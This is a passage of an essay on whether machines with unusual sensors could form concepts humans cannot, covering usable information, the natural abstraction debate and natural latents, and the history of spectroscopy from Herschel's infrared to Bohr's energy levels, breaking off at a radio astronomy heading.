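This follows from a general result called the data processing inequality. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state that if t is any function, t(Z) cannot have more mutual information with Y than Z has. A display can therefore lose information but not add any. If it is so dim that viewers mistake the color 5% of the time, the errors combine to 14% and only 0.416 bits get through. If it shows red for both sides, no information gets through. The display loses nothing as long as the viewer can work back from the colors to the readings, even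 if the colors do not resemble what the sensor detects.

The machine in this example has new access and no new concept. Everybody already has the concept of a coin landing heads.

### The parity of five bits

In the opposite case, people observe everything that matters. People and a machine see the same string of ten independent fair bits, and the machine sorts the strings by the *parity* of five particular positions, Y, which is 1 if an odd number of those five bits are 1s and 0 otherwise. Suppose the positions are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10. In the string 1011010011, the bits at those positions are 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1. Two of them are 1s, so Y is 0. Changing any one of the five bits would change Y.

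The ten bits together carry the full 1 bit of information about Y, so H(Y|X) is zero, and I(Y;Z|X) is zero for every possible sensor Z. But any set of bits that leaves out one of the five that determine Y carries no information about it, even if it includes the other nine. The missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and changing it flips Y. Someone who tested single bits, pairs, or even groups of four for a link to Y would find nothing.

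A category here is a function that gives each possible X a label. Formally, the claim about different categories is that the machine's label and a person's label both depend on X alone, yet the person's label may leave the machine's uncertain. Suppose the machine sorts strings by parity and the person sorts them by whether they begin with a 1. Half of the strings in each of the person's groups have odd parity, so knowing the person's label doesn't help predict the machine's.

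How hard the machine's category is to learn depends on what the person knows at the start. A person who knows the five positions can compute Y on paper in a few seconds. A person who knows only that the rule is the parity of some five positions has 252 candidates to consider, the number of ways to choose five positions from ten. Each randomly chosen string that comes with the correct answer has a 50% chance of ruling out any given wrong candidate. After 15 such strings, the chance that at least one wrong candidate survives is below 1%. Checking 252 candidates against 15 strings is tedious but possible.

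Someone with no hint is much worse off. There are 1,024 strings of ten bits, and 2 to the power of 1,024 ways to sort them into two groups, which is too many to check. The person has to come up with the idea of parity. The limits that Fodor, Chomsky and McGinn discuss would matter here, because they restrict which hypotheses people can form. But people did form this hypothesis, and a sixth sense would not have helped anyone form it.

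A sensor that lit a lamp whenever Y was 1 would save people work, but it would do so by calculating Y from the ten bits they already have.

A case can involve both obstacles. Suppose the ten bits arrive as radio pulses, which people cannot perceive. Without a receiver, people have no information about Y. A receiver that prints the bits gives them all the information they need, but they still can't predict Y until they know the rule. Someone who saw only that the machine succeeded and people failed might well blame the failure on the radio waves alone.

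### Usable information

The ten bits count as fully informative about Y under mutual information, even for a person who doesn't know how to use them. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but a person with limited computing power may be unable to do so in time.

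Their remedy is to define information relative to the observer's abilities. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the observer can use. Each rule takes an observation and assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y, and its penalty is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the value that turned out to be true. H_V(Y|X) is the smallest penalty that any rule in V can achieve using X, and H_V(Y) is the smallest penalty without using X. The *usable information* is the difference:

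I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible rule, this measure equals Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller V, it depends on the observer, so *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls it "observer-relative". Xu and colleagues also require that the observer can always ignore X, so observing X never makes the best achievable prediction worse.

In the parity example, let V contain all rules that consult at most four of the ten bits. The best of these rules gives each answer a probability of one half, so the usable information is zero. It can stay at zero even if the rules use all ten bits. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, gives each bit a weight, adds up the weights of the bits that are 1 and converts the total into a probability. Any such total is uncorrelated with the parity of five bits, so the method does best by ignoring the bits. Adding the rule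 "check whether the number of 1s at these five positions is odd or even" to V raises the usable information from 0 to 1 bit, with no change in the data.

Processing the data can have the same effect. Xu and colleagues describe a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. The original and the encrypted text carry the same Shannon information about, say, the message's topic, but a reader who understands ordinary language can use only the original. Decryption therefore creates usable information. This does not violate the data processing inequality, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, because such processing adds no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. A display could also create usable information by printing the five relevant bits of the ten in red, so that a viewer would need only to count the red 1s.

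Pencils, notation and computers enlarge the set of rules people can apply. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging such a set, V, never worsens the best achievable prediction, since the old rules remain available. An assisted mind can therefore predict at least as well as an unassisted one from the same observations. The formal counterpart of a concept people cannot form would be a category about which the machine's data contain plenty of Shannon information, but hardly any that an assisted mind could use, however good its tools. Nobody can write down the set of rules open to an assisted mind, because nobody can survey future aids.

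Cryptography provides a possible example. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse, so the input gives much more usable information about the output than the output gives about the input. A machine with the secret key to a cipher could sort encrypted messages by topic, while people without the key could not, even though they could see every character. The obstacle would be computational, and anyone who obtained the key could overcome it.

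Usable information measures prediction, and it differs from understanding in two ways. First, it depends on the best rule in V, whether or not the observer has found that rule. A person with pencil and paper can apply the parity rule, so they have the full 1 bit of usable information even before anyone has thought of parity. Second, if V includes running a copy of the machine's network, people can use all the information the machine uses, as with the hospital that owns an accurate network but has no theory of the disease.

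### The natural abstraction hypothesis

These definitions leave open whether a machine that has the same data as people will divide it up as they do. The best-known argument that it will is the natural abstraction hypothesis of John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher. In his slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he describes abstraction as summarizing the information from one chunk of the world that is relevant "far away". A container of gas has a huge number of molecules, but someone across the room who wants to predict what the gas will do needs little more than its temperature, pressure and volume.

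*Natural Abstraction* hypothesizes that, in most physical systems, the information that matters far away has many fewer dimensions than the system itself. It also hypothesizes that these short summaries are the concepts humans typically use, and that a wide variety of learners will arrive at approximately the same ones. Wentworth thinks something like the first claim, about the world, must often be true, or science would not work as it does. If the second claim, about minds, is also true, step 4 of the umwelt argument is usually false, because a machine with strange sensors would still tend to form categories that match human ones.

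*Abstractions are not Natural*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, rejects the hypothesis. It argues that when two systems form the same abstractions, the reason is almost entirely that the systems resemble each other. In one thought experiment, two systems have identical goals and the same freedom to explore, but one sees the world through a color camera and the other through an otherwise identical black-and-white camera. If only the first forms an abstraction for "blue", the difference comes from the cameras. The post suggests that for any abstraction, one could build a system that fails to form it by changing what the system observes.

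Color images have more mutual information with surface color than black-and-white images do, because surfaces of different colors can produce the same shade of gray. But a black-and-white system could still group objects by color by comparing pictures taken with and without a blue filter, which darkens yellow objects much more than blue ones. This grouping would be useful if color predicted anything relevant to the system's task.

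The post's other main example involves two systems with identical observations but different goals. They play a game on a grid of 36 pixels, each black or white, and can flip one pixel at a time. System A scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. System B scores points for black pixels in the central four-by-four square and white pixels around the rim. Both have to keep their programs short, so neither can list what to do in every situation. The author expects A to develop the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and B to develop "middle square" and "outer rim". This imagined experiment clearly illustrates how categories can differ without any difference in access. Such differences can be mild, since a reader can understand both sets of categories from one paragraph.

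By the end of the post, the hypothesis would need four conditions: similar sensors, similar environments, similar constraints and selection pressures, and similar goals. The author complains that this many conditions bring it close to the trivial claim that identical systems will share abstractions.

A commenter who defends the hypothesis replied that only a shared environment is essential. Systems do not need similar sensors, although the more their sensors differ, the more capable they must be before they converge. As evidence, the commenter notes that humans cannot see infrared, ultraviolet, microwaves or radio waves, but all of these became useful abstractions as human capabilities grew. The commenter also rejects the conditions about goals and constraints, and says that the hypothesis would be refuted if highly capable, general-purpose systems with different goals did not converge. In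 principle a system could do without natural abstractions, for instance by simulating everything at the level of quantum physics, but this would take exponentially more computation, so the commenter expects nearly all highly capable systems to use them.

The history of infrared supports the part of this reply about sensors, but it is a biased sample, because people can only list the invisible quantities for which they eventually formed concepts. The appeal to capability also lets a defender explain away any failure to converge by calling the system too weak, so a fair test would have to establish how capable the systems were before looking at their concepts.

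The post also anticipates the point that humans can learn what a honeybee's dance means. It answers that only people who set out to understand bees learn this, and only after years of study. This is the weak version of the umwelt argument, in which learners don't share abstractions by default but can come to share them by trying. In the post's only example of a creature that could never acquire a particular concept, a tarantula attends lectures on Bulgarian history and still has no concept of Bulgaria. The post attributes this to the spider's information-processing hardware, not its eyes.

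### How observers outgrow their sensors

Wentworth discussed the role of the senses in more detail with the researcher Martín Soto in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (Soto, 2024). Soto asked whether pressure is a natural abstraction only for creatures that care about large-scale patterns, and not for one that cares where a single molecule is. Wentworth replied that pressure would still be the right summary for that creature. Because molecular motion is chaotic, an observer without extremely precise measurements can't predict where a molecule will be much later any better than it could from temperature, pressure and volume alone. An observer can choose to discard further information, but it can't track distinctions that its observations don't reveal.

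Soto concluded, and Wentworth agreed, that natural abstractions depend on the observer, because an observer with different receptors could distinguish different states of the gas and might then summarize it differently.

Soto went on to explain why the dependence might fade, so this is less of a concession to the umwelt argument than it sounds. People have built thermal cameras and can now track differences in infrared almost as easily as if they perceived them directly. Two capable observers who started with different receptors would both keep extending their reach this way and end up able to distinguish much the same things. Wentworth made the stronger claim that there are basically no natural abstractions humans couldn't pick up if they needed to. Soto found this expectation reasonable but wanted quantitative arguments for it, and the conversation doesn't include any.

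### Convergence without naturalness

A post from May 2026, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, takes a position between these two. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs evolved similar shapes from very different ancestors because they all had to move quickly through water. Biologists call this convergent evolution. The post proposes that learners likewise arrive at the same abstractions under similar pressures in similar environments. The strongest pressure is to save memory and computation. An exact physical description of an apple has about 10²⁵ variables, but treating the apple as one object leaves only a few, such as its position and momentum. The author expects even aliens to have arithmetic and approximate objects.

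Convergence can also be fragile. The body shape that sharks and dolphins share depends on their having a spine. Octopuses, which have none, hunt in the same sea with very different bodies. The author lists sensors among the things abstractions may depend on, and writes that agents relying on vision learn different abstractions from those relying on sonar or smell.

The post's most detailed example, however, is about image classifiers' categories rather than their sensors. Classifiers mostly agree with people about ordinary photographs, but a barely noticeable change to a picture of an apple can make a classifier confident that it shows a toaster. The classifier and the people are looking at the same pixels, so the classifier must have learned a somewhat different category, and ordinary photographs don't reveal the difference. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers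 across copies of each image at several resolutions, and the resulting categories were much closer to human ones. The changes that still fooled these classifiers made sense to people. For example, an image of an elephant altered to be classified as a dinosaur had green skin and spikes. Here a change in training brought the machine's categories closer to ours without changing what it could detect.

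One commenter on the post granted that agents with different senses might have some abstractions of their own, but expected them to share many others. The commenter argued that the important pressures are nearly universal, because every learner has to predict well and use its resources efficiently. The remaining disagreement is about what proportion of abstractions are shared, and experiments on systems with different sensors could help to settle it. The platonic representation hypothesis, which the post mentions as an academic idea related to natural abstraction, has prompted comparisons between trained networks.

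Another exchange in the comments was about whether categories depend on the coordinates a learner uses to represent things. Colors that are close together in one standard color coordinate system are often far apart in another, so a learner that groups nearby points would form different groups in each. A defender of natural abstractions replied that research on them uses information theory to avoid this problem, and gave the example of a set of dots that came from two random sources and were then smoothly distorted. The distorted picture has no visible clusters, but its shortest description still involves two sources.

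Mutual information does not depend on coordinates, so the display's use of red and blue made no difference in the coin example. The distorted dots show that usable information can change with the coordinates, because the two sources were still recoverable from the data but the defender admitted that the human eye could not pick them out. A person could have exactly the machine's information in an inconvenient form and reasonably conclude that the machine was detecting something else.

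### When translation is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell proved a theorem that addresses part of this dispute. They ask when one learner can be certain that its concept corresponds to something in another learner's model, without knowing in advance what that model looks like.

Two learners, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models include two observables, X₁ and X₂, which might be measurements in two different places. Each model also includes a *latent variable*, which is a quantity that the learner does not observe directly but uses to explain the observables. The theorem makes two assumptions:

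- **Agreement.** Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation.** Each learner's latent variable accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so that they are independent once its value is known. If X₁ and X₂ are two batches of rolls of a loaded die, the way the die is loaded is a mediator. Once you know it, one batch tells you nothing more about the other.

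Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever mediator Bob uses, if and only if hers also satisfies *redundancy*, meaning that X₁ alone determines the latent variable, and so does X₂ alone. The color of a bicycle is roughly redundant across a photograph, because any small patch of the frame reveals it. A latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is one, at least approximately, because any sizable portion of the gas reveals the temperature, and separate portions are nearly independent once the temperature is known.

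To prove this, first suppose that Alice's latent variable is redundant, meaning that X₁ and X₂ each determine it. It is then information that they share, and Bob's mediator accounts for everything they share, so his mediator must determine it too. Conversely, suppose that Alice has her guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his mediator, because once X₁ is known, it has no remaining uncertainty that could be connected with X₂. Alice's latent variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent variable must be a function of X₂ too, and is therefore redundant.

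Wentworth and Lorell also show that the result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. For example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and records whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Unless the coin is almost fair, both batches give the same answer. If every bias is equally likely, the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the answer from the first. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines Carol's answer to within about 0.12 bits.

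For learners with different sensors, the important assumption is that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell explicitly allow further observables on which the two learners differ, but the guarantee covers only latent variables that explain the connection between X₁ and X₂. Suppose the systems with the color camera and the black-and-white camera both predict the brightness of two parts of a room. If a single lamp lights the room, its strength could be a natural latent for both systems. The theorem does not guarantee this for "blue", which explains nothing about the brightness that both systems predict.

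If a machine receives only radio echoes and people receive only light, they may have no observables in common, and then the theorem does not apply. Translation may still be possible, because people could put the echoes on a screen, which would give them the same observables. But to meet the theorem's assumption of agreement, they would have to learn to predict the echoes as well as the machine does, which could take a great deal of study.

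The guarantee also holds in only one direction. If a human concept is a natural latent, the machine's mediator determines it, so the human concept is somewhere in the machine's model, but the machine may also track much more. To address the worry about alien abstractions, human concepts would have to determine the machine's, which requires the machine's latent variable to be natural. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that a translating function exists. That function might be as hard to find or compute as the one that decrypts a message, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that learners still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

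Their evidence that concepts converge in practice is encouraging, but most of it comes from learners with similar inputs. They point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests they had already picked out the likely meanings, and that language models contain many features people can interpret. But babies have the same senses as the adults who teach them, and language models learn from text that people wrote.

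Many categories are not natural latents. For example, the parity of five out of ten independent bits is not a natural latent, however the ten bits are divided into X₁ and X₂. At least one part will lack one of the five bits, and that part can't determine the parity. Parity is therefore not guaranteed to be translatable, but a person can learn it from one sentence.

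## Spectroscopy, from invisible rays to energy levels

Spectroscopy is the study of light spread out by wavelength with a prism or similar device. Its history is a good test of the umwelt argument because for about 140 years people kept detecting things they could not see and then had to make sense of the results. At each step one can ask whether they lacked data, like the people who could see only the outside of the coin's box, or a concept, like those who had all ten bits but had never thought of parity.

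### Heat beyond the red

In early 1800 the astronomer William Herschel was looking for a filter that would let him observe the sun safely. He noticed that some colored glasses let through a lot of heat and little light, while others did the reverse. To find out which colors carried the heat, he cast a spectrum onto a table with a prism, put a thermometer with a blackened bulb in one color at a time, and kept a second thermometer in the shade for comparison. According to American Scientist's *Herschel and the Puzzle of Infrared* (2012), violet light raised the thermometer an average of 2°F above room temperature, green 3¼°F and red 6⅞°F. The readings were still rising at the red end, so he moved the thermometer into the dark area beyond it.

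Herschel reports in *Experiments on the Refrangibility of the Invisible Rays of the Sun* (1800) that a thermometer rose 6½ degrees in ten minutes when the center of its bulb was half an inch past the last visible red. At an inch and a half, it still rose 3⅛ degrees in the same time. A second thermometer in the same place also rose, but by only 2¾ degrees. Later that day, under a stronger sun, he found more heat just outside the red than in the middle of it.

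The thermometer was a transducer that turned radiation Herschel could not see into the visible height of a column of mercury. He already had the concepts he needed to describe the result. Newton had taught that sunlight consists of rays that a prism bends by different amounts, and Herschel concluded that some of the sun's rays bend less than red ones and are invisible. John Leslie, an authority on heat, reported that he detected nothing beyond the red with his own instrument, but experiments by the Royal Society later showed that he was wrong.

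It took much longer to work out what the invisible rays were. In his April paper, Herschel argued that light and radiant heat were probably the same thing, because one should not assume two causes where one will do. By November he had changed his mind, largely because of a graph on which he had plotted both the heat and the brightness he saw at each point of the spectrum. The two curves had different shapes and peaked in different places.

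As American Scientist explains, Herschel lacked the concept of *sensor response*. What any sensor reports at a given wavelength is the product of two things:

reading = power received × sensitivity of the sensor

The eye is most sensitive to yellow-green light and its sensitivity falls to zero in the infrared, while a blackened thermometer absorbs across the whole spectrum, so the two give different curves for the same sunlight. Herschel's brightness curve mostly showed the sensitivity of the human eye, and it would have looked almost the same if the sun had shone equally at all wavelengths. He also argued that nature does not seem to use one mechanism for two different senses, and so he mistook a difference between his senses for a difference between two things in the world.

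Herschel had no concept of wavelength and measured distance along the table in inches, so he had no familiar scale to extend to infrared. Section 1's reply that infrared is an easy case, because anyone who understands light need only extend such a scale, overlooks this history. In *Infrared metaphysics*, Chang and Leonelli (2005) call the unity of light and infrared "an extremely difficult thing to establish". They examine the arguments of Herschel and two later pioneers, Macedonio Melloni and John William Draper, who all at first held that different effects of radiation come from different kinds of ray. Melloni and Draper later gave up this view, but Chang and Leonelli find that neither the three men's observations, nor simplicity, nor the usual standards of explanatory power gave them a compelling reason to do so. That judgment covers only what the three knew. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell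 described light as an electromagnetic wave, and his theory does not restrict such waves to the lengths that eyes detect.

### Darkened silver beyond the violet

Herschel had also left thermometers an inch beyond the last violet light for twelve minutes. He saw only small fluctuations and concluded that no rays there had any perceptible power to heat or illuminate.

The German scientist Johann Wilhelm Ritter expected to find invisible rays beyond the violet, though for a bad reason. He followed *Naturphilosophie*, a movement that believed nature is organized in opposite poles, like those of a magnet. If there were heating rays beyond the red, he thought, there should be opposite rays beyond the violet. According to Skulls in the Stars' *The discovery of ultraviolet light* (2024), he first looked for cooling rays and found none. He then turned to silver chloride, a salt that darkens in sunlight.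 *The Discovery of the Invisible Rays of the Solar Spectrum* notes that Scheele had described its reactions to light in 1777. On 22 February 1801 Ritter cast a spectrum onto paper coated with the salt. Sebastian Hollstein, writing for the University of Jena, reports that the paper turned especially dark near the violet end, where no color was visible. Ritter announced the discovery in a letter a few lines long.

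Ritter's coated paper was also a transducer, turning radiation into a dark patch. It registered rays that Herschel's thermometers had not detected, so each instrument, like the eye, had a limited range. Ritter was mistaken about what he was looking for, but his concept of it led him to look in the right place.

### Dark lines and the elements

The next major discovery involved light that people could already see. In 1814 the Bavarian glassmaker Joseph von Fraunhofer found hundreds of dark lines in the sun's spectrum, a few of which William Hyde Wollaston had seen in 1802. Sunlight had always reached human eyes with these narrow gaps in it, but the eye has only three types of color receptor and blends all the wavelengths arriving from one direction into a single color. A prism makes the gaps visible by sending each wavelength to a different place, because people are good at telling places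 apart.

Fraunhofer checked that his apparatus was not producing the lines by rearranging the distances. *Fraunhofer Lines* (2020) recounts that the lines persisted in every arrangement, which convinced him that they belonged to sunlight itself. He measured their wavelengths with a grating of thin, evenly spaced wires. According to EBSCO's *Fraunhofer Invents the Spectroscope*, he also used the lines as fixed marks to measure how much different kinds of glass bend each part of the spectrum, which helped him make better lenses. He did not know what caused the lines.

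The physicist Gustav Kirchhoff and the chemist Robert Bunsen, colleagues at Heidelberg, found that they could identify a metal by the light it gave off in a flame, whatever it was combined with. *Chemical Analysis by Observation of Spectra* (1860) describes how they melted a bead of a metal's salt onto a loop of platinum wire, held it in a hot, faint flame, and viewed the light through a prism. Each metal gave bright lines at fixed positions. They tried chlorides, bromides, iodides, oxides, sulphates and carbonates of the metals in several kinds of flame, and the positions did not change.

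The method was very sensitive. They exploded three milligrams of a sodium salt in the far corner of a 60-cubic-meter room, so the salt could make up at most one part in twenty million of the air by weight. Within minutes, the flame in front of their instrument turned yellow and showed a strong sodium line.

Kirchhoff had also worked out why the sun's lines are dark. A glowing gas absorbs the same wavelengths it emits, so its bright lines turn dark when a brighter source with a continuous spectrum shines through it. Kirchhoff and Bunsen report that lithium's red line turned black when they sent full sunlight through a flame containing lithium. A dark line in sunlight therefore identifies an element in the sun's atmosphere, 150 million kilometers away.

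They also found two blue lines that belonged to no known element, and announced a fourth metal in the same family as lithium, sodium and potassium. Bunsen named it cesium, from the Latin for sky blue. Ten liters of the spa water held only two milligrams of cesium chloride, according to the Royal Society of Chemistry. He had a chemical factory evaporate 12,000 gallons, which would have held about ten grams of the salt. This was enough for him to measure an atomic mass of 128.4, not far from the modern 132.9, as the American Physical Society reports. In 1861 the two men announced another new metal, rubidium, named for its dark red lines. The richest source they had found was the mineral lepidolite, according to an account from the time reproduced by Today in Science History.

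The rule that every element has its own spectral lines was new, but cesium and rubidium fitted easily into the existing concept of an element. A chemist of 1800 would have understood Bunsen's claim at once.

### One new element and two false ones

The same reasoning soon led to the discovery of helium. During the solar eclipse of August 1868, astronomers saw a bright yellow line in the light of the gas at the sun's edge. More careful measurement put it at about 587.6 nanometers, where no known element had a line. At first it had been natural to attribute the line to sodium, which emits a pair of yellow lines at 589.0 and 589.6 nanometers. All three wavelengths look the same yellow to the naked eye, but a prism separates them. The English astronomer Norman Lockyer attributed the line to an unknown element, which was named helium, from the Greek for sun. In 1895 the chemist William Ramsay found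 a gas with the same line in a uranium mineral, which let chemists study helium in the laboratory.

Green lines from two other sources looked like equally good evidence for two more new elements. In 1864 William Huggins examined the Cat's Eye Nebula, a glowing cloud of gas, and found strong green lines, which we now place at 500.7 and 495.9 nanometers. They matched no substance known on earth, and astronomers came to call the supposed element nebulium. During the eclipse of August 1869, Charles Young and William Harkness independently saw a green line at 530.3 nanometers in the corona, the sun's thin outer atmosphere. The supposed element became known as coronium, and in 1898 a team of Italian chemists claimed to have found it in gases from Vesuvius.

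Nebulium and coronium do not exist. In 1870 the evidence for each of them, as for helium, was a spectral line that nobody could match to a known substance. Only helium turned out to be a new element, and no closer look at the lines alone could have shown this. Other mistakes were simpler. In 1886 Eduard Linnemann announced an element, "austrium", based on lines that turned out to belong to the recently discovered gallium, and the strange lines that astronomers found in quasars in the 1960s were familiar ones at greatly stretched wavelengths. The lines attributed to nebulium and coronium were harder to explain, because the explanation depended on knowing why an atom emits lines at particular wavelengths.

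### Balmer's formula

Many early investigators tried to answer that question with an idea from music. A plucked string vibrates at a basic frequency and at whole-number multiples of it, so they looked for simple ratios of this kind between spectral lines. Hydrogen seemed promising because the frequencies of its first, second and fourth visible lines are in the ratio 20 : 27 : 32, as if they were three overtones of one deep note. But on that scale the third line falls at 30.24, which is not a whole number, and nothing explains why the other overtones are missing. Arthur Schuster showed in 1881 that the approach was inadequate, according to MacTutor, an online archive of the history of mathematics.

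Four years later Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found the pattern. Balmer, in *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen* (1885), started from Anders Ångström's precise measurements of the four visible lines. He noticed that their wavelengths are a single number multiplied by 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8. If the second and fourth fractions are rewritten as 16/12 and 36/32, the numerators are the squares of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each denominator is 4 less than its numerator. With the constant rounded to 364.5 nanometers, the formula is

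wavelength = 364.5 nm × n² / (n² − 4)

The table compares it with measurements that Balmer used. The first three lines are red, blue-green and violet. The last is in the ultraviolet, and Huggins measured it in the light of white stars.

| n | n² / (n² − 4) | Wavelength from the formula | Measured wavelength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9/5 | 656.10 nm | 656.21 nm |
| 4 | 16/12 | 486.00 nm | 486.07 nm |
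| 5 | 25/21 | 433.93 nm | 434.01 nm |
| 8 | 64/60 | 388.80 nm | 388.75 nm |

Balmer's own value for the constant, 364.56 nanometers, brings the first three predicted wavelengths within about 0.01 nanometers of Ångström's figures. The formula also predicted a fifth line, at 396.97 nanometers, which Balmer had never heard of. He suspected that the formula might not hold generally, until a colleague, Eduard Hagenbach, told him that Hermann Vogel had measured a hydrogen line at 396.9 nanometers. Further lines in the ultraviolet also fitted the formula.

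Balmer's rule, which he found from the visible lines alone, also covered lines that people could not see. But he did not know why it worked. He supposed that replacing the 4, which is the square of 2, with the squares of other whole numbers would give further series of lines, all with the same constant. More series do exist, but not at the wavelengths he predicted. Replacing the 4 with a 9 and keeping the constant puts the first line of the new series at 833 nanometers, but Friedrich Paschen found it at 1,875 nanometers in 1908. Balmer died in 1898 without learning what his formula meant, according to the Linda Hall Library.

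### Energy levels

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr explained the formula in 1913. According to the physics of the time, an electron circling a nucleus could have any amount of energy and would radiate continuously as it spiraled inward, so a hydrogen atom should not give sharp lines at all. Bohr proposed that the electron can have only certain energies, and that it emits light only when it drops from one to another. The allowed energies, or *energy levels*, are

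E = −13.6 eV / n²

where n is 1, 2, 3 and so on. An electronvolt (eV) is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt, and the minus sign means that the electron is bound to the atom. It takes 13.6 eV to free an electron from the lowest level, as an energy diagram in the magazine Spectroscopy shows.

When the electron drops, the atom emits a single packet of light that carries away the difference in energy. The light's wavelength in nanometers is about 1,240 divided by that energy in eV. For example, a drop from the third level (−1.51 eV) to the second (−3.40 eV) releases 1.89 eV, so the wavelength is 1,240 / 1.89, or about 656 nanometers, which is hydrogen's red line.

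Balmer's formula follows if every drop in his series ends on the second level. The energy released from level n is 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/n²), so

wavelength = 1,240 / [13.6 × (1/4 − 1/n²)] = (4 × 1,240 / 13.6) × n² / (n² − 4)

The number in front of the fraction comes to 364.7, almost exactly Balmer's constant, and the 4 is the square of 2, the number of the level where the electron lands. Drops that end on the third level give a 9 in place of the 4 and also a different constant, which is why Balmer's guess about the other series failed. Bohr could also calculate the 13.6 without taking it from the spectrum, using the electron's mass and charge and Planck's constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency.

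An energy level can be described as a combination of concepts physicists already had, such as energy, electrons and whole numbers, but the combination contradicted the mechanics that gave those concepts much of their meaning. Extending a familiar scale doesn't lead to the idea that an atom can have an energy of −3.40 eV or −1.51 eV but nothing in between. Physicists soon abandoned Bohr's picture of electrons in definite orbits but kept the energy levels.

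### What the green lines were

An atom that loses electrons has a different set of energy levels, and so emits different lines. In 1927 the American physicist Ira Bowen used this to explain nebulium. The two green lines correspond to energies of 2.476 eV and 2.500 eV, a difference of 0.024 eV. Oxygen that has lost two electrons has two low levels this far apart, and it emits the lines when it drops from the same higher level to one or the other.

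Nobody had seen these lines in a laboratory because the drops that produce them are very improbable. An ion takes tens of seconds on average to make one, compared with about a hundred-millionth of a second for an ordinary drop. In any gas that people could then make, another particle would hit the ion long before it emitted the light. The gas in a nebula is so thin that the ion usually has time to emit it. Physicists call such lines forbidden, although they are only rare.

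Coronium took longer to explain. Around 1940 Walter Grotrian and Bengt Edlén identified the green line of the corona as a forbidden line of iron that has lost 13 of its 26 electrons. Stripping that many electrons from iron requires a temperature above a million degrees, far hotter than the sun's surface, and nobody had expected the corona to be so hot. Both puzzles involved familiar elements in conditions that no laboratory had produced. Solving them required the concept of an ion's energy levels, which did not exist when astronomers first saw the lines.

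### New concepts, and how long they took

Spectroscopists could mostly describe what they detected using concepts they already had. Herschel had "ray" and Bunsen had "element", so both could state what they had found in words their colleagues knew. But explaining the findings often required concepts that nobody had. People sometimes answer the umwelt argument by saying that instruments merely feed new data into existing concepts. That is false as a general claim, and the umwelt argument is right on this point.

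However, the new concepts did not correspond to the missing senses. Herschel could immediately describe his invisible rays in Newton's terms, while explaining the hydrogen lines required the strange new idea of energy levels, even though three of the lines in the table are visible to anyone with a prism. If a lack of receptors made concepts hard to form, Herschel's rays should have been harder to describe than the visible hydrogen lines.

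The delays were long in both cases:

| Observation | Explanation | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Heat beyond the red, 1800 | Light is an electromagnetic wave that can have any wavelength, 1860s | About 60 years |
| Dark lines in sunlight, 1814 | Elements in the sun's atmosphere absorb their own wavelengths, 1859 | 45 years |
| Green lines in a nebula, 1864 | Forbidden lines of ionized oxygen, 1927 | 63 years |
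| Yellow line at the sun's edge, 1868 | A new element, isolated in 1895 | 27 years |
| Green line in the corona, 1869 | Forbidden line of highly ionized iron, around 1940 | About 70 years |
| Balmer's formula, 1885 | Energy levels, 1913 | 28 years |

These figures are a poor measure of how hard each concept was to form. Helium needed no new concept beyond the element itself, but still took 27 years because chemists had to come across some of the gas. Bohr relied on Max Planck's work of 1900 and Ernest Rutherford's discovery of the atomic nucleus in 1911, so the work he needed did not exist for much of the 28 years after Balmer. The figures also show only how long the concepts took to invent. Learning them is much faster, and a chemistry student today can calculate the wavelength of hydrogen's red line in a few minutes.

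People eventually formed all of these concepts, but some might have looked impossible to form. Suppose that in 1880 someone had a machine that predicted hydrogen's spectral lines perfectly, and that a number inside it tracked the electron's energy level. Physicists would have compared that number with vibrations, overtones and every other concept they had, and found no match. They could have searched for decades without learning whether the concept was merely new or impossible for them to form.

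The solved cases do not show that every such search will succeed, because they leave out the puzzles that remain open. Astronomers have known since about 1920 of broad dark bands in starlight that has passed through interstellar gas, but they have identified the source of only a few of the hundreds now on record. Most astronomers expect the rest to come from large molecules, in which case existing concepts would be enough and only the laboratory match would be missing. But astronomers had similar expectations about nebulium in 1870, and those turned out to be wrong.

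## Radio astronomy and false-color images

Herschel's and Ritter's rays lay just beyond the edges of the visible spectrum, but radio waves are much further away. Astronomers receive them at wavelengths from about a millimeter to tens of meters, thousands to tens of millions of times longer than those of visible light, and no human organ responds to the faint ones that arrive from space. For more than three centuries after Galileo, astronomers worked only with light in or near the visible range, as Kellermann, Cordes and colleagues (2009) point out in *The exploration of the unknown*. In the 1930s they began to receive signals from a range that nobody had any experience with. For each of the main discoveries that followed, one can ask whether a category for the thing already existed and whether its discoverers knew about that category.

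### Jansky's hiss

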